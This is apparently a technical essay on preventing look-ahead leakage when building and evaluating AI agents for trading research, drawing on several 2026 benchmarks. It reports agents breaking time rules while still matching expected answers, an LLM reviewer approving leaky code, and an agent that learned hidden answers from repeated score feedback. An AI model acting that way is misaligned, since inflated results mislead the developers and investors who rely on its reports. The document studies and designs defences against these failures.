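| Quarter to 31 March 2025 | 18 November 2025 | Loss of $12 million |

Each query returns the latest figure available at the simulated time. Suppose a trader buys shares only in companies whose latest known quarter was profitable, and one company publishes an estimate for the quarter ending 31 March but later reports a loss. In mid-April the database has no figure for that quarter, so it returns the previous quarter's. In June it returns the estimate, and in December the loss. An ordinary database would overwrite the estimate and list the loss under 31 March, so a backtest would avoid the shares from April, seven months before the company reported the loss. Keeping only the final report would also be wrong, because a real trader in June could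 read the estimate.

The database also needs to record the time of day, because Bloomberg Law published its article at 18:21 New York time, after the stock market had closed.

Database designers call data bi-temporal when it records both when a fact was true and when the database recorded it. *post-graph-rag* (2026) applies the idea to a search system for agents. When a newer fact replaces an older one, the system marks the old one as expired instead of deleting it, so a developer can reconstruct what the system would have answered before the correction.

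An agent that has to apply the dates itself can break a task's time rules even when the database has the right dates. *BuySideFlow* (Bo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine combinations of agent and model on 408 research tasks using a Chinese financial database, and audited 900 runs on 100 of the tasks. Of the 380 audited runs with correct results, 193 had broken the task's time rules. The most common error was confusing one kind of date with another, for example using an annual report for a December decision because its period ended in December, although it was published the following March.

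Those 193 runs matched the expected answers on the original data. When Bo and colleagues altered the data to test them, 111 gave wrong results and two crashed. In one case, a fund manager's appointment took effect on 23 December but became public on 25 December. The agent had retrieved the disclosure date but still included the appointment in an answer for 24 December.

A safer harness filters records by date before the agent sees them. *OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives every record an availability time and withholds the record until then. A company filing becomes available when the US regulator accepts it, figures calculated from a price bar when the bar closes, and news 30 minutes after publication. The outcomes used for scoring are in files and columns that the agent can't read.

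An agent's memory also needs to be cut off at the task's date. If a developer replays Monday's task after the agent has completed Friday's, the agent's notes may contain Friday's news even though the documents stop at Monday. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) filters each memory entry by when the system observed the event. A cache built later is acceptable if its entries include these times. *What Could the Agent See at 19:05?* (2026) also filters office records by who could read them, so that an agent working for one employee doesn't see another's files.

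### A leak that passed review

*AQuA* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems of agents that do trading research. One searches for formulas that predict returns, and the other develops neural networks. In an earlier version, one agent wrote the code for new model inputs and another reviewed it for look-ahead.

One proposed input was the volume traded since the open, divided by a daily volume. The code used the current day's total as the divisor, which nobody knows until the close. The reviewer approved the input, which sounds as if it uses only past data.

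For example, suppose 300,000 shares have changed hands by 11:00 on two otherwise identical mornings. The ratio at 11:00 is 0.30 if the day's total turns out to be 1 million, and 0.10 if it turns out to be 3 million. A low ratio therefore signals to the model that heavy trading is still to come. Dividing by the average daily volume of the previous 20 days would remove the leak.

Guo and colleagues became suspicious because the model's predictions were far better than those from comparable inputs, and because the advantage disappeared when they re-split the evaluation data. A manual audit revealed the cause. Cutting off the data at 11:00 would have exposed it immediately, because the day's total would then have been 300,000 and the ratio 1.

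The reviewer had judged what the ratio was meant to measure instead of checking which bars the code read. Guo and colleagues conclude that a language model's review of another model's code is only advice, because both models can miss the same kinds of error. The danger is greater in a system that learns from its own experiments, since it can store a false success and use it to guide later work.

### Approved operations only

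In the current version of AQuA, people fix the data splits, input definitions, prediction targets and scoring program before the search begins. The agents can't write code for any of these. The formula agent combines approved operations, such as

rank(corr(return, volume, 20)) − rank(std(return, 20)).

This formula ranks each asset by how closely its returns and trading volume moved together over the last 20 days, then subtracts its volatility rank. Every operation over time reads only a window that ends at the current moment, and every comparison between assets uses only values from that moment.

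No combination of these operations can use later data, so the agent cannot write a formula that uses the full-day total at 11:00. If every input at time t depends only on data up to t, then an operation that reads inputs from t or earlier gives a result that also depends only on data up to t. The same holds when that result becomes the input to another operation, however long the formula.

The guarantee holds only if the raw data and the operations are correct. It doesn't cover the fill, so a backtest could still use a bar's close to decide to buy at that same bar's open. People have to check these parts, but they can do it once instead of reviewing new code for every idea.

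The second system lets its agent change a neural network's layers, training objective and other settings. It trained on data for US shares from 2010 to 2019, left 2020 unused as an embargo, and kept 2021 to 2025 for the final test. During the search, the agent saw only scores on a validation set from the end of the training period. This protection is weaker than the limit on operations, because a person with access to the data could still look at the test results. Guo and colleagues treat that as a matter for audits.

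The best network's predictions had a correlation of 0.084 with returns over the next 30 minutes, compared with 0.061 for the best of five other models. A strategy based on the network's predictions had a Sharpe ratio of 2.50 after assumed trading costs of 0.02 per cent. When the researchers set every parameter using only data from before each test segment, the ratio was about 2.0, which is a fairer figure but still high for a real strategy. Because the predictions cover only half an hour, the ratio may depend heavily on the assumed costs, and nobody has tested the strategy in live trading. The formula system reached a correlation of 0.190 on cryptocurrency data, but this figure is probably inflated because the same validation data guided the system's search.

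Guo and colleagues did not run the restricted and unrestricted versions on the same task, so these results don't show how much the restrictions helped. They also did not measure how many good ideas the restrictions kept the agent from trying. The agent can't add a data source, invent a new type of calculation or change the prediction target. A good idea that needs any of these must wait until a person has written and checked the code. Fonseca's checker has a similar drawback, since it rejects some harmless pipelines.

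*EDM-ARS* (2026) describes a looser restriction for research agents that work with education surveys. The system rejects a study design if any predictor comes from the same survey round as the outcome or a later one. Its agents still prepare the data themselves, so it needs other safeguards. These include a review of any model whose predictions are suspiciously accurate, though a small leak could pass that review.

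### Agents that find their own data

FinCosmos, the November 2026 benchmark by Cao and colleagues, lets the agent search freely for data and checks what the agent delivers. A language model plays an investor who has a strategy in mind and reveals details only when asked. The agent has up to six turns of five minutes each to find data on the web or through financial data services, write a backtest and report the results. The investor sets a cutoff date, and the agent may not use any data from after that date.

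The agent can still access later data, so this design detects leakage instead of preventing it. Programs fail the session if any row of the delivered data is dated after the cutoff. They also check that each trade is dated after its signal, and that the company had already announced any accounts used for the trade. Each of four agents attempted ten tasks three times.

| Agent and model | Data within the cutoff | Trades after their signals | Trades reproduce the reported return |
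|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol | 24 | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Kimi Code, Kimi K3 | 9 | 10 | 0 |

Not all the failures were look-ahead, because a session also fails if the agent delivers nothing the programs can check. The short turns contributed to such failures, as 70 per cent of them hit the time limit. But the investor was a poor judge of leakage. Of the 35 sessions that satisfied the investor, 15 failed at least one of the two date checks.

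Checking dates can't catch every later correction. U.S. Global Investors restated its earnings per share for the quarter to 31 March 2026 from $0.23 to $0.21. If an agent downloads a table that lists the new figure beside the original announcement date, the table will pass a date check even though the $0.21 figure was published later.

Feedback can also carry information from one attempt to the next. An agent with a memory received scores after every session and passed all ten tasks, after a median of 34.5 sessions on each. Cao and colleagues warn that such scores can reveal parts of the investor's hidden strategy. They recommend that published results come from agents that are no longer learning.

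### Headlines released by the minute

Wang's trading benchmark, rta-bench-1, controls the data the agent sees and also checks the finished run. It covers a rising market in 2026, a falling one in 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. The agent decides at the market close, sees a headline only if it was published before then, and has its orders filled at the next open. If a headline has a date but no time, the harness treats it as published at the end of that day. When a time is uncertain, the rules are meant to release the headline too late rather than too early.

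Wang recorded 91 runs of six models and used a regression to split each run's return into the part explained by exposure to the whole market and to styles such as growth shares, and a remainder called alpha. No run had a statistically significant alpha. In 2026, the models' average returns with company names hidden ranged from −0.6 to 8.1 per cent, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 12.1 per cent. The agents called a model once per decision and had no tools, so these results don't show whether more elaborate agents have skill.

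In 18 further runs with two of the models, Wang deliberately let the agents read headlines from the evening after the close. Their returns did not improve measurably. For shares with evening news, decisions beat the market by an average of 0.53 per cent over five days when measured from the close, though this could be chance. Measured from the next open, the average gain over the market was zero, because the price already reflected the news. A realistic fill price can therefore limit the effect of a leak.

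In a separate test of memory, Wang found that GPT-5.6 Luna's guesses about how individual shares moved in 2022 had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, compared with 0.25 for moves after its cutoff. Showing the model company names did not improve its forecasts, so it may not have used these memories. Wang still lists scores from remembered periods separately.

### Live tests

In a live test, the agent can't read or remember the outcome, because it hasn't happened yet. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes agents for institutional investors, suggests such tests as an alternative to backtests.

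Live tests take a long time to show whether an agent has skill. In Wang's runs, which lasted about a year each, the standard error of a run's alpha was typically 7.2 percentage points a year. To distinguish a real alpha of 3 points from zero, a developer would need a standard error of about 1.5. Since the error shrinks with the square root of time, this would take (7.2/1.5)², or about 23 years. A 50-day test, the length of the published live benchmark LiveTradeBench, would have a standard error of about 16 points. A forecasting agent can be tested faster if it answers many unrelated questions at once.

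Live tests are also hard to repeat. Two runs of the same model over the same period, differing only in their random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. A developer can run several copies of an agent at once, but can't go back and add live runs for days that have passed, whether for the same agent or for a model released later.

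A developer who tests several agents live and reports only the best one is still using the outcomes to choose, so the developer should fix the list of agents and the end date before the test starts.

A compromise is to record everything an agent could see, with arrival times, and replay it for models with earlier training cutoffs. Cai and colleagues used 44 trading days from March to May 2026, after the stated cutoffs of all five models they compared. The latest cutoff was only a month or two earlier, which leaves little margin for error in the published dates. As with Hindcast, testing newer models will require newer recordings.

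### A specification for the harness

Before running an agent, a designer can list every signal in the harness, who may read it and whether it will exist in real use.

| Signal | Who may read it, and when | Will the agent have it in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Prices, news, accounts and documents | The agent, from their availability time | Yes, if the real feed is equally fast |
| The agent's memory and caches | The agent, but only entries from before the decision | Yes |
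| Results of the agent's earlier actions | The agent, once the outcome is known | Yes, after the same delay |
| Rewards from later outcomes, labels and a teacher's answers | The training program, during training | No |
| Validation scores | The developer or a search agent, between versions | No |
| Final test outcomes and hidden tests | The scoring program, after the developer has fixed the agent | No |
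| Tests or proof checkers | The agent, during the task | Only if the user has the same check |

The harness should enforce the table by keeping forbidden data out of the agent's reach. A coding agent gets a repository without later commits, and a forecasting agent searches a dated archive. If an availability time is uncertain, the designer should use the latest plausible one. The specification should also state the model's training cutoff, because these controls can't block what the model learned in training. For training, the designer also has to remove examples whose rewards depend on data from the test period.

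The specification should then state which price or score counts. A trade fills at a price available after the decision, and its result includes trading costs. If a bar doesn't show whether the price reached the stop or the target first, the backtest assumes the result that is worse for the strategy being tested. For other tasks, the harness scores the answer the agent submitted, even if an earlier attempt was better.

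An episode may end when the agent or user stops it or when time runs out, but not because of a comparison with the answer key. In FinCosmos, the simulated investor can declare the work finished only by citing messages or files that meet each goal, which a real investor could also do. The benchmark also has an optional rule that ends a session when the evaluator's scores stop improving, but Cao and colleagues switched it off for their experiments. Results obtained with that rule on would apply only to users who can run the same evaluator.

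The harness should save every input, reply and fill so that someone else can replay the run and change the data that comes after each decision. The designer should also plant a few leaks to confirm that the replay detects them.

The table has to include the inputs to each calculation as well as the result. For the volume ratio that AQuA's reviewer missed, the day's total volume would be marked "available at the close", and the harness would block the calculation at 11:00.
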